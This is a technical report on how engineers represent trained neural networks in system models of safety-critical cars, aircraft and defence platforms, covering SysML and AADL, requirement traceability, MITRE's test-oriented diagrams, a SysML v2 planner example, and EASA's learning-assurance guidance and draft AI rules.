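# Representing machine-learned components in system models of safety-critical vehicles, aircraft and defense platforms

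## Why a trained network does not fit an ordinary system model

Model-based systems engineering (MBSE) is the practice of describing an aircraft, a car or a weapons platform in one machine-readable model instead of separate documents. Engineers use the model to state what every part must do, to check that the parts fit together, and to show a regulator that each requirement has a test. These uses all assume that someone can write down what a part should do before anyone builds it.

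With a machine-learned part, nobody writes the behaviour down first. A pedestrian detector in a car, for example, gets its behaviour from training on data. Aviation texts call such a part a "machine learning constituent" and ISO calls it an "AI element". This report uses *learned component* for both.

### What a system model holds

The *parts* of a system model are the pieces of the system, such as a camera, a computer or a brake controller, and larger parts contain smaller ones. *Ports* are the points where parts exchange data or energy. Each port has a type, so a tool can reject a connection between a port that sends a temperature and one that accepts a switch position. *Behaviour* covers a part's actions and states, and *constraints* are formulas over its attributes, such as a mass limit or a deadline.

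The same model also contains the requirements. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) describes four kinds of link between a requirement and the architecture. Engineers derive the requirement from a higher one, allocate it to a part, mark the design element that satisfies it, and attach the verification that checks whether the element does satisfy it.

Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) places requirements and design on the descending left arm, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation on the ascending right arm. Verification checks that a part meets its specification, while validation checks that the finished system serves its intended purpose. The *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (Lempia and Miller, 2009), a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration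 (FAA), describes the left arm. A team writes high-level requirements, designs the next level, writes more detailed requirements for each component in that design, and repeats the process until the requirements are detailed enough. Testing then moves back up through the same levels, from single components to the whole system.

Traceability is the record of these links in both directions. According to NASA's software handbook, teams keep this record to ensure that every requirement has a higher-level source and is addressed, and that they develop only what the requirements call for. This last purpose is important for safety because code that no requirement accounts for may behave unexpectedly in flight. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the tool vendor Parasoft describes a chain from system requirements to high-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code,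 with tests linked to the requirements. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly.

The more harm a part's failure could cause, the more of this work it needs. Civil aviation assigns software a design assurance level (DAL) from A to E. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, these levels correspond to failures that are catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without safety effect, respectively. At levels A and B, someone other than the author has to review much of the work. Level E has no objectives. Carmakers use a comparable scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

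### SysML and AADL

The Object Management Group, a standards consortium, maintains SysML, the most widely used language for system models. Version 1 dates from 2006 and grew out of UML, a language for software design. Hugues (2023), in *SysMLv2 as a DMSL to support AADLv2 Semantics and Analysis*, recounts that the consortium called for a second version in 2017. It wanted to start afresh without the UML legacy and, in a phrase from the time, to "drain the semantics swamp" of version 1. The Object Management Group (2025) gave version 2 final approval in July 2025.

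SysML v2 is built on KerML, a small kernel language with formally defined meaning. It has a textual notation alongside the diagrams and a standard programming interface that lets other tools read and change the model. In *Exploring SysML v2 for Model-Based Engineering of Safety-Critical Avionics Systems*, Ahlbrecht, Lukić and colleagues also list system variants, analysis cases and verification cases among the additions. They modelled two programs that share one avionics computer, including their ports and timing (the server program runs every 700 milliseconds), and used a script to generate the computer's configuration file from the model. The Object Management Group's page *SysML v2* warns that the language "is not a panacea" and needs conformant tools, a sound method and skilled people.

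AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, is narrower. Hugues traces it to 1999 and the US Army's Comanche helicopter, whose developers replaced 75% of the software in one rebuild and 50% in another. SAE International, the engineering standards body, adopted the language in 2004. AADL has fixed categories such as thread, process, processor and bus, with defined rules for how they execute, so before any code exists, a tool can work out whether every thread will meet its deadline. On a health-monitoring system for the CH-47 Chinook helicopter, six weeks of this "virtual integration" revealed 20 major problems and, by Hugues's account, avoided a 12-month delay in a 24-month programme. That estimate comes from the institute that builds AADL's reference tool, and nobody can test it by rerunning the programme without virtual integration. Work is under way to express AADL's concepts as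 a library inside SysML v2.

### One requirement, from sentence to test

Lempia and Miller's worked example is the thermostat of an infant incubator. Its top goal is to keep the infant at a safe and comfortable temperature. A use case under that goal describes the thermostat turning the heater on when the air temperature falls below the desired range and off when it rises above it. Lempia and Miller also list the assumptions behind the thermostat's design. The sensor is accurate to ±0.1°F over at least 68 to 105°F, and the air in a properly shut incubator warms or cools by no more than 1°F per minute. They give a reason for each assumption. For example, if the air could warm faster, the thermostat might not switch the heater off in time.

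Hatcliff, Robby and colleagues (2025), in *Model-based Development for seL4 Microkit/Rust with Integrated Formal Methods using HAMR*, took this example all the way to running code. In their model the heater controller is a part with four input ports, for the current temperature, the two ends of the desired range and the operating mode. Its single output port carries the heater command, and it runs once every 1,000 milliseconds. The requirement labelled REQ_MHS_2 becomes a clause in the controller's contract:

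*if mode = Normal and current temperature < lower limit, then heater = On*

The team's tool chain, HAMR, translates the clause into two forms. The first is a condition that a program called Verus tries to prove about the controller's code for every permitted input. The second is a true-or-false function that checks the results of automatic tests, so a developer can run thousands of tests with random temperatures and modes. HAMR then generates a report that links the requirement's label to the clause in the model, the proof condition and the test function. Hatcliff and colleagues are also applying the same tools beyond this textbook example, to an experimental mission computer for small tube-launched drones.

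Results like these go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common way to draw one, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A *goal*, drawn as a rectangle, states a claim. A *strategy*, drawn as a parallelogram, gives the reasoning that breaks the claim into smaller ones. A *solution*, drawn as a circle, points to evidence. *Context* elements record the circumstances in which a claim applies. Black-headed arrows mean "supported by", and white-headed arrows mean "in the context of".

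For the incubator, the goal might be that the controller keeps the air in the desired range, and the strategy might be to argue that it meets each of its requirements in turn. The claim about REQ_MHS_2 would then rest on two solutions, the Verus proof and the test report, in the context of a sensor that works from 68 to 105°F. Real assurance cases are far bigger. According to Yu and colleagues, one for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 documents.

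### Where the chain breaks

Engineers can still do the work at the top of the V when the part is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. They can write a requirement such as "The detector shall report every pedestrian in the vehicle's path", and they can easily draw the detector as a part with a port for images and a port for detected positions.

The heater clause compares two numbers, but the matching clause for the detector would begin "if the image contains a pedestrian", and nobody knows how to write that condition in terms of pixels. The National Academies raise the same problem with a car in an image. More careful wording helps only partly. A team can rule that a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian and a figure on a poster does not, but "wheelchair" and "poster" have no pixel definition either.

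Without the condition, Verus would have nothing to prove, and the automatic tests could not check whether an output is correct. Random pixels are easy to generate, but no function can supply the right answer for them. For camera images, the answers have to come from people who label the objects, and people make mistakes. The assurance case is also weaker, because its strategy was to argue over detailed requirements, and there are none.

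Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe the same mismatch from the certification side in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They write that the intended behaviour emerges from training, not from "shall" statements. Humans cannot read a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a reviewer cannot trace a weight to the requirement it serves.

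Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, also fails as a measure for neural networks. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski insists on measuring coverage only with tests written from low-level requirements, since those describe what the software should do. Low coverage in ordinary software reveals missing tests or code without a purpose. But every neuron in a neural network takes part to some degree in processing every input, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

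Engineers can still trace and test the program that runs a network on board like any other code, because it consists of ordinary arithmetic. But they have to check that the network behaves the same on the small embedded computer as it did on the powerful machines used for training.

A trained network can behave repeatably and still behave in ways that nobody specified, so randomness is not really the obstacle to fitting it into a system model. EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, writes on its working group's page of AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi and colleagues answer that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. They seem right about networks with frozen weights, which should give the same output for the same input.

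How poorly a trained network fits an ordinary system model also depends on its task. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Testers can presumably use the old algorithm to find the right answer for any input, but they have no such reference for a pedestrian detector.

### Errors, shifts and surprises

Teams have to rely largely on testing to verify a detector. Formal methods can certify that some classes of small pixel changes will not alter a network's answer, but the National Academies report that these methods do not scale to large networks. Testing finds errors, and the National Academies expect that perception systems built with machine learning will never be free of them. Distance, darkness and fog make images ambiguous. Training data has gaps and wrong labels, and training tends to favour common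 cases over rare ones. A network can also learn to rely on the wrong cue, as one system did when it told bears from dogs by the snow in the background.

Engineers have always built safe systems from imperfect parts. An incubator's thermometer, for example, may be off by up to 0.1°F, but that limit applies to every reading, so designers can leave room for the error. A pedestrian detector's error rate is an average over a set of images. It does not limit the error on the next image, where the detector could miss a pedestrian entirely.

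The average also applies only to the kind of data it was computed from. *Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the training data and the data the component receives in service, and the National Academies give three causes. The vehicle may enter conditions that the training data covered poorly, simulated training scenes may differ from real ones, or rare cases may become common, as when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital.

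The usual protection is to keep the system inside its *operational domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work. For a highway driving system, these might be freeways, daylight and good weather. The vehicle then has to recognise when it is outside those conditions, such as in fog, and it may use another learned component to do so. The incubator's designers could check their assumptions about the thermometer on a bench, but a learned fog detector makes errors of its own, so it has the same weakness as the component it protects.

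Even inside the domain, new kinds of object keep appearing on roads and in airspace, which the National Academies call open worlds. A system has to detect these objects, and its developers then have to collect data and retrain it, repeating the process for as long as the system is in use. Detection is hard because a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network may represent it as familiar, and the system then won't flag it. More varied training data helps but may not cover every way objects can differ.

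Estimates of how well a component detects novelty assume that the novelties used in testing resemble future ones, and nobody can check that before deployment. Of the report's findings, this poses the biggest problem for an ordinary system model. The model can record the assumption, but there is no verification evidence to link to it until the vehicle is on the road.

### The 2021 statement of concerns

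Aviation's standards bodies had reached a similar judgement four years earlier. In April 2021 SAE International published AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which reviews whether the standards for airborne software, hardware and systems are compatible with typical machine-learning development. EUROCAE published the European edition as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), and describes it as a gap analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used".

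The standards include DO-178C for software, DO-254 for hardware and ARP4754 for aircraft systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, none was designed for specifications that come from data or for probabilistic design techniques. The joint committee also worried about whether training data is sufficient, unintended behaviour that ordinary testing is poor at finding, and how to connect a probabilistic component to neighbouring components that engineers treat as deterministic.

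Reports differ slightly on how harshly the committee judged the existing standards. In *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, Warwick reports that they were found "not adequate" for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, while Bezzecchi and colleagues report that traditional methods were found not sufficient on their own. The milder account fits what the committee did next, which was to keep the old standards and draft a new layer for machine learning between the system level and the software and hardware levels. As of December 2026, the new document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, is still a draft. EUROCAE aims to publish it on 31 December, and the first edition will leave out the two most demanding assurance levels.

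Engineers who need a learned component in a system model today therefore choose among five ways to represent it. The most conservative is to draw it as an ordinary block with declared inputs, outputs and limits, and leave its inside unmodelled. Another is to treat the training data and operating conditions as the specification. Automotive safety engineers tend to derive what the component must achieve from the hazards of the whole vehicle. Specialists in formal methods prefer to assume that the network will sometimes be wrong, and surround it with contracts and runtime monitors. Engineers in defence programmes often start with the mission outcome and work down to the evidence about the component.

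## The learned component as a block with declared inputs, outputs and limits

Engineers often put a part into a system model without knowing how it works inside. A carmaker that buys a radar, for example, draws a block with the range, update rate, power draw and message format from the radar's data sheet, and leaves out the supplier's firmware. The conservative approach is to model a neural network the same way.

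There is a fairly strong case for modeling a learned component as a block with declared inputs, outputs and limits. Most of what a systems engineer needs to know about a component concerns its surroundings: which sensor feeds it, how late its output may arrive, which computer runs it and which part acts on the output. SysML can already express all of this. A team that stays within the standard language also keeps its tools and its links from requirements to tests, and it can start before anyone agrees on how to specify a neural network.

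Real models give the argument some support. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) compared 62 controllers from Simulink, a block-diagram tool for designing control systems. Half were conventional and half had an AI component at their core. In the paper's electric motor example, a learned block replaces the formulas that control the current, and the surrounding structure stays the same. Ports, interfaces and nested subsystems made up 68–72% of the controllers, while the core control logic made up very little. Modelling languages therefore already handle most of what such a model contains.

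Ready-made libraries reduce the work further. DSIAC's *Applying the Autonomous Ground Vehicle Reference Architecture to MBSE* (2024) describes SysML libraries for the US military's autonomous ground vehicles. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures* (Damera and Baras, 2026) presents a library for ROS 2, a framework in which a robot's software consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. It defines eight common kinds of node, including planners, controllers and perception pipelines. A tool generates the code for each node's connections from the model, and the developer supplies the algorithm. That algorithm could presumably be a neural network or a conventional search routine without any change to the model.

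A team still has to decide what the block includes. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) includes the trained network, the data pipeline that prepares its inputs and any post-processing of its outputs. That seems sensible, since a mistake in rescaling an image can affect the output as badly as a mistake in the network.

### MITRE's ground vehicle

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, applied this approach to an autonomous ground vehicle with lidar, radar, several cameras and GPS. In *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024) added an AI planner to a SysML model from the Army Research Laboratory, then changed the model's diagrams to highlight the planner and its connections.

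They did this mainly to help testers. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, and small changes in the input can alter them. The guidebook lists model-based systems engineering among the key enablers of the department's newer approach to testing.

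Pomales and colleagues recommend a use for each of the main SysML diagrams:

| Diagram | What engineers record in it | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Block definition | The planner as a part, with its inputs and outputs | See what they can feed in and measure |
| Internal block | Connections between the planner and its conventional neighbours | Rank test cases by the data that crosses each connection |
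| Parametric | Limits on outputs, accuracy, confidence and computing load, and the expected operating conditions | Check the limits automatically and compare the conditions with the training data |
| Activity | Which steps the AI performs and which steps people perform | Find the human decisions before and after each AI step |
| Sequence | The order of messages to and from the AI component | Look for dependencies and bottlenecks |
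| Requirement | Requirements that engineers derive for the AI part, including the choice of model technology | Plan tests, including how to protect private data |

The team also uses stereotypes, which are labels that add properties to a standard SysML element. One stereotype marks a requirement as AI-related so testers can tell it from the others. Another marks the component itself and records the type of model (such as a language model or a vision model), the library or product it came from, the training dataset, and any further data the component has taken in since deployment. The detail in the last two entries depends on how much the developer is willing to reveal.

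Pomales and colleagues match the diagrams to seven challenges in testing:

1. Testers cannot see how a learned component's parameters lead to its decisions.
2. Its behaviour changes as developers update it, and a full retest each time may cost too much.
3. Human reviewers struggle to judge its performance and to assign responsibility.
4. Its training data may be biased or fail to match the conditions of use.
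5. Attackers may reach it indirectly, for example by poisoning its training data.
6. It has limited awareness of context.
7. Testers need to make good use of whatever the developer reveals about its inner workings.

The diagrams are probably most useful for the first of these challenges, because a tester who can't look inside the planner has to work with its inputs and outputs, which the block diagrams list. They help with biased data only if someone has described the training set well enough to compare it with the operating conditions. The second challenge leads to diagrams of the retraining process, which raise their own problems.

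Pomales and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing limited awareness, that testing whether a system applies "common sense" can be long and expensive, and needs people to judge the results. They suggest that engineers organise reusable collections of test cases in use case diagrams and adapt them for each new AI model. But they add that creating a model of the system "in and of itself will not mitigate the issue", and that rigorous behavioural testing is still necessary. The same seems true of other gaps in knowledge. For example, adding detail to the planner's model won't show what the planner does at a washed-out track if nobody knows.

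The 2024 work offers plausible but untested recommendations, with example diagrams. It reports no measurements of whether testers found more faults or worked faster, and the team left measuring the usefulness of each recommendation to future work. In a later MITRE presentation, *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose a trustworthiness metric that a test lead fills in from checklists. The checklists cover whether the requirements define hardware limits for the system and whether there is a procedure for swapping out the AI model. If hardware limits are defined, testers should test up to them; if not, they should test the hardware until it fails. Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to pilot the metric, and they report no results for the 2024 diagrams.

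### Modelling how the component learns

MITRE's stereotype has one entry for the training dataset. Raedler, Mangler and Rinderle-Ma (2023) go further in *Model-Driven Engineering Method to Support the Formalization of Machine Learning using SysML* and model the whole learning task. They want mechanical engineers, who know the machine, and data scientists, who know the algorithms, to work from one description.

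They arrange the model in packages that follow CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-mining projects. One of their two cases is a weather station that predicts the weather from its own sensors and an online forecast. The engineer starts with ordinary blocks for the station and its sensors. The next package describes the data they deliver, including each file's encoding and each column's format. The *date_date* column, for instance, is stored as text, and a stereotype marks it as a date and time.

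Each processing step is then its own block. One converts the date format, and another merges the two files on columns that the engineer names. Other blocks split the data into training and test sets, apply two regression algorithms, and compute measures such as the mean absolute error. A state diagram fixes the order of the steps, which the connections between blocks only partly determine. For example, the connections allow the dates to be converted before or after the files are merged.

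In the second case, a camera photographs a 3D print after each layer, and a pre-trained network helps compare the photo with a picture of the intended layer. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the printer stops, which saves the remaining filament. Because someone else trained the network, the system model treats it as a block and describes the scaling and comparison of the images in more detail than the network. The method also has a *BlackBox* keyword for steps whose workings are secret or unknown.

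Raedler and colleagues tested the method with six computer scientists and six mechanical engineers, who had to explain a model, change a file type and add a processing step. Their average usability ratings for the tasks ranged from 71 to 77 out of 100, which counts as good. The researchers caution that most participants knew little data science and might not be able to model an application of their own. They also suspect that participants were partly rating the drawing tool.

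For safety engineers, the method's main weakness is that the model does not specify what a block outputs. The output depends on the code behind the stereotype, and Raedler and colleagues acknowledge that different programmers may therefore produce different results from the same model. An engineer can use the model to trace where the data came from and what happened to it, which is valuable when something goes wrong, but cannot use it to predict what the trained component will do with a new input.

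The French research programme Confiance.ai has modelled the engineering work needed for a trustworthy AI-based critical system. In 2024 it was using a modified version of Arcadia, a systems engineering method, and its tool Capella to set out the activities and their order. It had tried individual techniques on use cases, but had not yet tried the whole chain of techniques on a single use case. Such a process model could help a team avoid skipping a step, but like Raedler and colleagues' method, it does not specify how the finished component should behave.

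### A learned planner in SysML v2

In the textual notation of SysML v2, the block and its limits take only a few lines. The following example describes a planner that receives a list of obstacles and produces a path, with distances in metres:

```
port def ObstaclesIn { in item obstacles : ObstacleList; }
port def PathOut { out item path : PlannedPath; }

part def LearnedPlanner {
    @LearnedPart { modelType = "neural network"; trainingData = "offroad-v3"; }
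    port obstaclesIn : ObstaclesIn;
    port pathOut : PathOut;
    attribute confidence : Real;
}

requirement def KeepClear {
    doc /* The path shall stay at least 1 m from every reported obstacle. */
    subject planner : LearnedPlanner;
    attribute minClearance : Real = 1.0;
    assume constraint { planner.obstaclesIn.obstacles.maxError <= 0.2 }
    require constraint { planner.pathOut.path.clearance >= minClearance }
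}
```

The first two lines define two kinds of port, one that takes in a list of obstacles and one that sends out a path. The types *ObstacleList*, *PlannedPath* and *LearnedPart* would have their own definitions elsewhere in the model. The line *part def LearnedPlanner* begins the definition of the planner as a reusable type, so several vehicle models can use it.

The line that starts with @ serves the same purpose as MITRE's stereotype. *Towards the Formal Verification of SysML v2 Models* (Molnár, Graics and colleagues, 2024) explains that metadata replaces stereotypes in version 2. The next two lines give the planner one port of each kind. The *confidence* line declares a number that other parts can read, for example to slow the vehicle down when the number drops. The line does not guarantee that a planner reporting a confidence of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten, although *Uncertainty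 Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) proposes richer ways to express uncertain quantities.

The *doc* line of the requirement *KeepClear* states it in a sentence for human readers. In version 1, that sentence and the requirement's links would have been the whole requirement. The *subject* line names the part that must meet the requirement, and *minClearance* sets the minimum distance at 1 metre. The *assume* line limits the requirement to cases where every reported position is within 0.2 metres of the true one. The *require* line compares the path's clearance, meaning its smallest distance to any reported obstacle, with the minimum. Engineers can combine such pairs of assumptions and guarantees across many parts.

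This requirement avoids the pedestrian detector's problem with pixels, because the planner's input is already a list of positions. A computer can generate random lists, run the planner and check every clearance, so the approach works better for planners than for detectors. Some of the difficulty moves to the detector, though, because the requirement covers only *reported* obstacles, and a pedestrian whom the detector missed is not on the list.

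A tool can also do less with this model than with the incubator's thermostat. Molnár and colleagues describe the language's formal meaning as declarative, which makes it easy to check whether a given case obeys the model but does not help to derive one. Given a recorded obstacle list and path, a tool can evaluate *KeepClear* as true or false. It cannot work out which path the network would output, because the model does not describe how the network computes a path. The @ line does not help either, since such annotations are labels that do not affect the model's formal meaning.

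### Two planners that fit the same block

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing a track from left to right at 1.4 metres per second, and the vehicle will reach the crossing point in one second. Network A plans a path 1.5 metres to the left of the pedestrian's current position, and network B plans a path 1.5 metres to the right. Both networks have the right ports, produce a path of the right type, and satisfy *KeepClear* with half a metre to spare. One second later, the pedestrian is 2.9 metres from A's path but only 0.1 metres from B's, so a vehicle following B's path hits the pedestrian.

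An engineer could repair the requirement by measuring clearance from each obstacle's predicted position. Predicting how people move would probably require another learned component. The revised requirement might still allow a path that forces a driver behind to brake hard, or one that is safe only on dry ground. Each repair is worth making, but together they lead towards a complete written specification of safe driving, and engineers trained a network because no such specification existed.

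Research on self-driving cars suggests that this problem also arises outside invented examples. A common way to judge a learned planner is to measure how far its path lies from the one a human driver took, and a maximum distance would be an easy limit to put on a block. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports results for VaVAM, a driving model, controlling a simulated car. Its plans lay a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in episodes that ended in a collision, and 2.0 metres in episodes that it completed. A limit of 1.5 metres would have accepted at least half of the plans from the collision episodes and rejected at least half of those from the completed ones.

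The same work also compares planner versions that would be nearly impossible to tell apart using such a limit. An optimisation method shifted VaVAM's plans by only centimetres relative to the human path, yet its driving score rose by 16.5 points. Another model, UniAD, gained 9.5 points even though its plans moved slightly further from the human path.

The difference arises because a planner's outputs change the inputs it gets next. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a comparison with recorded drives tests a planner only in situations the human driver got into. On the road, the planner has to deal with the situations it creates itself. Small deviations may add up until the car is in a situation the planner handles badly.

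Planners also differ widely in how well they perform once they control the car. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test with 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a planner with hand-written rules. In a block diagram, all of them take a traffic scene as input and output a plan for driving through it.

A team that wants to put limits on a planner's outputs should check which measures predict good driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that a combined score for collisions, progress and other qualities had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance in simulated driving, although some planners ranked differently on the two. The collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45, so the measure with the most safety-related name is not necessarily the best predictor.

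The model also has to include the limits. In a conventional motor controller, engineers use a saturation block to cap the commanded current at a set value. Yusuf and Gaaloul found that such blocks are largely absent from AI-enabled controllers, even though the practitioners they surveyed expected to see them. Developers seem to rely on training to keep the outputs within bounds, which leaves reviewers with no block to trace a limit to. Many of the models were public examples and research benchmarks, so certified products may look better. Still, it is worrying that the limits are often missing, because declaring them is half of what this approach offers.

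### What testers can do with the block

Engineers who defend the approach can accept all of this and reply that a block is meant to show testers where to look, not to prove a planner safe. From *LearnedPlanner*, testers know to vary the obstacle list, record the path and the confidence, and find out what happens when the assumption about position errors fails. A test with moving pedestrians would then reveal Network B's mistake, and the engineers would add a requirement.

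The same model can also hold the tests. *Advancing DOD Test & Evaluation Through a System Profile* (Colombi, Jacques and Stern, 2025) extends SysML with a small set of test elements. A *measure* has a minimum acceptable value, a desired value and a current value. A *test event* covers the schedule and location, a *test card* describes what to do, and a *test point* holds one run with its settings and result. A *test observation* records a problem, the person who has to fix it and the configuration in which the fix worked. Test cards link to the requirements they verify.

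Students at the Air Force Institute of Technology used these elements for a six-rotor drone that inspects buildings. They flew it at heights of 8 and 10 metres and speeds of 1 and 2 metres per second. An early calculation in the model had predicted 19.8 minutes of flight on two batteries. One flight lasted 14 minutes, short of the required 15, and the next met the requirement. The students recorded the error in the calculation as a test observation. The project did not test a learned component, but it supports the defenders' point. The model's simple battery calculation was wrong, but the model was still useful because it kept the prediction, the requirement and the flight results in one place.

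In *IDDMBSE*, Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to robots with learned parts. They criticise the common practice of plugging AI components into a model as black boxes and adding the safety argument afterwards. They still use a SysML block with ports, but connect it to the robot's running software and to a simulator, so that test results flow back into the model. In a demonstration with three ground robots, the tools scored how well each robot's path met its mission requirement, and a negative score counted as a violation. Two robots passed with scores of 0.199 and 0.999. The third scored −0.04, and the tools recorded the failure in that robot's block.

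The information returned to the model still depends on what the tools measure. Damera and Baras's ROS 2 library includes a monitor that compares a running robot with its model every five seconds. When they made the lidar program send its data under the wrong name, in the wrong format or with the wrong delivery settings, the monitor reported each change. In the same trial, it correctly found all 11 programs and all 11 connections in place, although no simulator was running and every program sent placeholder messages with default contents. A planner that sent dangerous paths in the right format would also have passed, because the monitor did not check what the messages contained.

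The defenders' reply seems right about planning tests, and that is a good reason to draw the block even for a component that nobody can specify. It is less convincing about what the tests establish. A team that has flown a drone at 8 and 10 metres can reasonably expect it to behave similarly at 9, because the physics of flight changes smoothly between the two. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page by the Department of Defense's test office, says that machine learning has no underlying theory to justify that step, and that small variations in the input often cause chaotic changes in the output. A planner that passes with a pedestrian at 8 metres and at 10 may still fail at 9, and nothing on the block would lead a tester to test at 9.

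## The training data and operating conditions as the specification

Training data can help a tester predict where a learned planner will fail. The planner will probably handle a pedestrian at 9 metres if the data contain thousands of pedestrians at that distance, but if they contain none, 9 metres is a good distance to test. Avionics engineers have built an approach on this reasoning. Because the data determine what a learned component does, they want to specify, trace and verify the data, and the conditions the data cover, as they would requirements.

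### Examples in place of a written specification

According to the National Academies, an ordinary component has a written functional specification, but "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples".

Using training data as the specification for the pedestrian detector avoids having to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A photograph with a box drawn around each person works as a small requirement that the detector produce those boxes when given that photograph. A large collection of such photographs can cover wheelchairs and posters without anyone having to define either.

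The designers must then specify what data to collect. The National Academies suggest starting with a catalogue of driving scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. For each scenario and learned component, the designers state how much data they need and how it must vary, for example in the height, colour and speed of other vehicles. They then collect a trial batch and plot accuracy against the amount of data. Suppose the error rate is 8% with 10,000 images and 4% with 40,000. If the trend continues, each halving of the error takes four times as much data, so 2% would need 160,000 images and 1% would need 640,000. The team can weigh the cost of collecting that data against the cost of catching the errors elsewhere in the vehicle.

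A separate verification team should write its own data requirements. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, the National Academies consider that an important sign that the requirements are valid.

Training examples are still a weaker specification than the incubator's heater clause, which covers every possible temperature. The examples will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples produces a response between their labels. The US Department of Defense's test office says machine learning has no underlying theory for this step, which is the same as the step from 8 and 10 metres to 9.

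### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) turned this view into guidance for companies that want to certify a learned component. The main idea of the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, is *learning assurance*, planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The component should then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new data and small disturbances.

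Learning assurance applies to the learned component, including the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Everything else on the aircraft follows the existing standards. EASA draws the process as a W, an extension of the usual V. In the order that EASA gives, a team works through these steps:

1. It writes requirements for the component, including the conditions in which the component must work and the quality of the data.
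2. It collects, labels and prepares the data, and divides them into three independent sets. The training set adjusts the network's weights, the validation set helps the team choose between candidate models, and the test set stays untouched until the end.
3. It chooses the type of model, the training method and the performance measures.
4. It trains the model.
5. It measures the trained model on the test set and checks how well it handles unfamiliar inputs and small disturbances.
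6. It converts the model into the form that will run on board.
7. It repeats the checks on the converted model.
8. It reviews the data and the learning steps again in the light of the results.
9. It verifies that the component meets the requirements it received from the larger system.

The W has two low points, the training and the conversion. At the peak between them, the team has a trained and tested model that is not yet in an aircraft. EASA expects teams to go back and repeat steps many times. For example, a team that gets poor results on night-time images would go back and collect more of them.

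This process changes what traceability means. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers trace a particular version of a network back through its training run and the prepared data to the raw recordings. After an incident, investigators could find out which images went into the model and whether the labels were right, but they could not identify the weight that caused the error.

Training a component can also reveal requirements for the larger system. For example, a team may discover that the component works only if the camera image has a certain minimum brightness. EASA calls this a derived requirement, and the team has to pass it to the system's engineers and safety assessors. A system model is a natural place to record it, since the engineers who choose the camera and lights need to know about it.

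EASA limits the guidance to models that stay frozen after approval. For supervised learning, which trains models on labelled examples, it will initially refuse components at assurance levels A and B, the two most demanding for aircraft. For components trained on unlabelled data, it will initially accept only level D.

### Draft rules and a draft standard

None of this is binding yet. EASA's first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, are a draft for public comment. EASA published them on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

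The proposal uses EASA's scale of AI levels, which measures a system's authority. At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, which corresponds to Levels 1 and 2. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

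EASA's proposal aims to support the use of AI in the areas of aviation that the European Union's AI Act identifies, in line with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It also aims to create a framework that the rest of aviation can adopt later. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety.

Comments closed in March 2026, and in September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which was planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, will adapt the general standards to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error). The agency also intends to consider large language models. Until the rules are in force, it handles applications case by case,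 using special conditions based on the concept paper.

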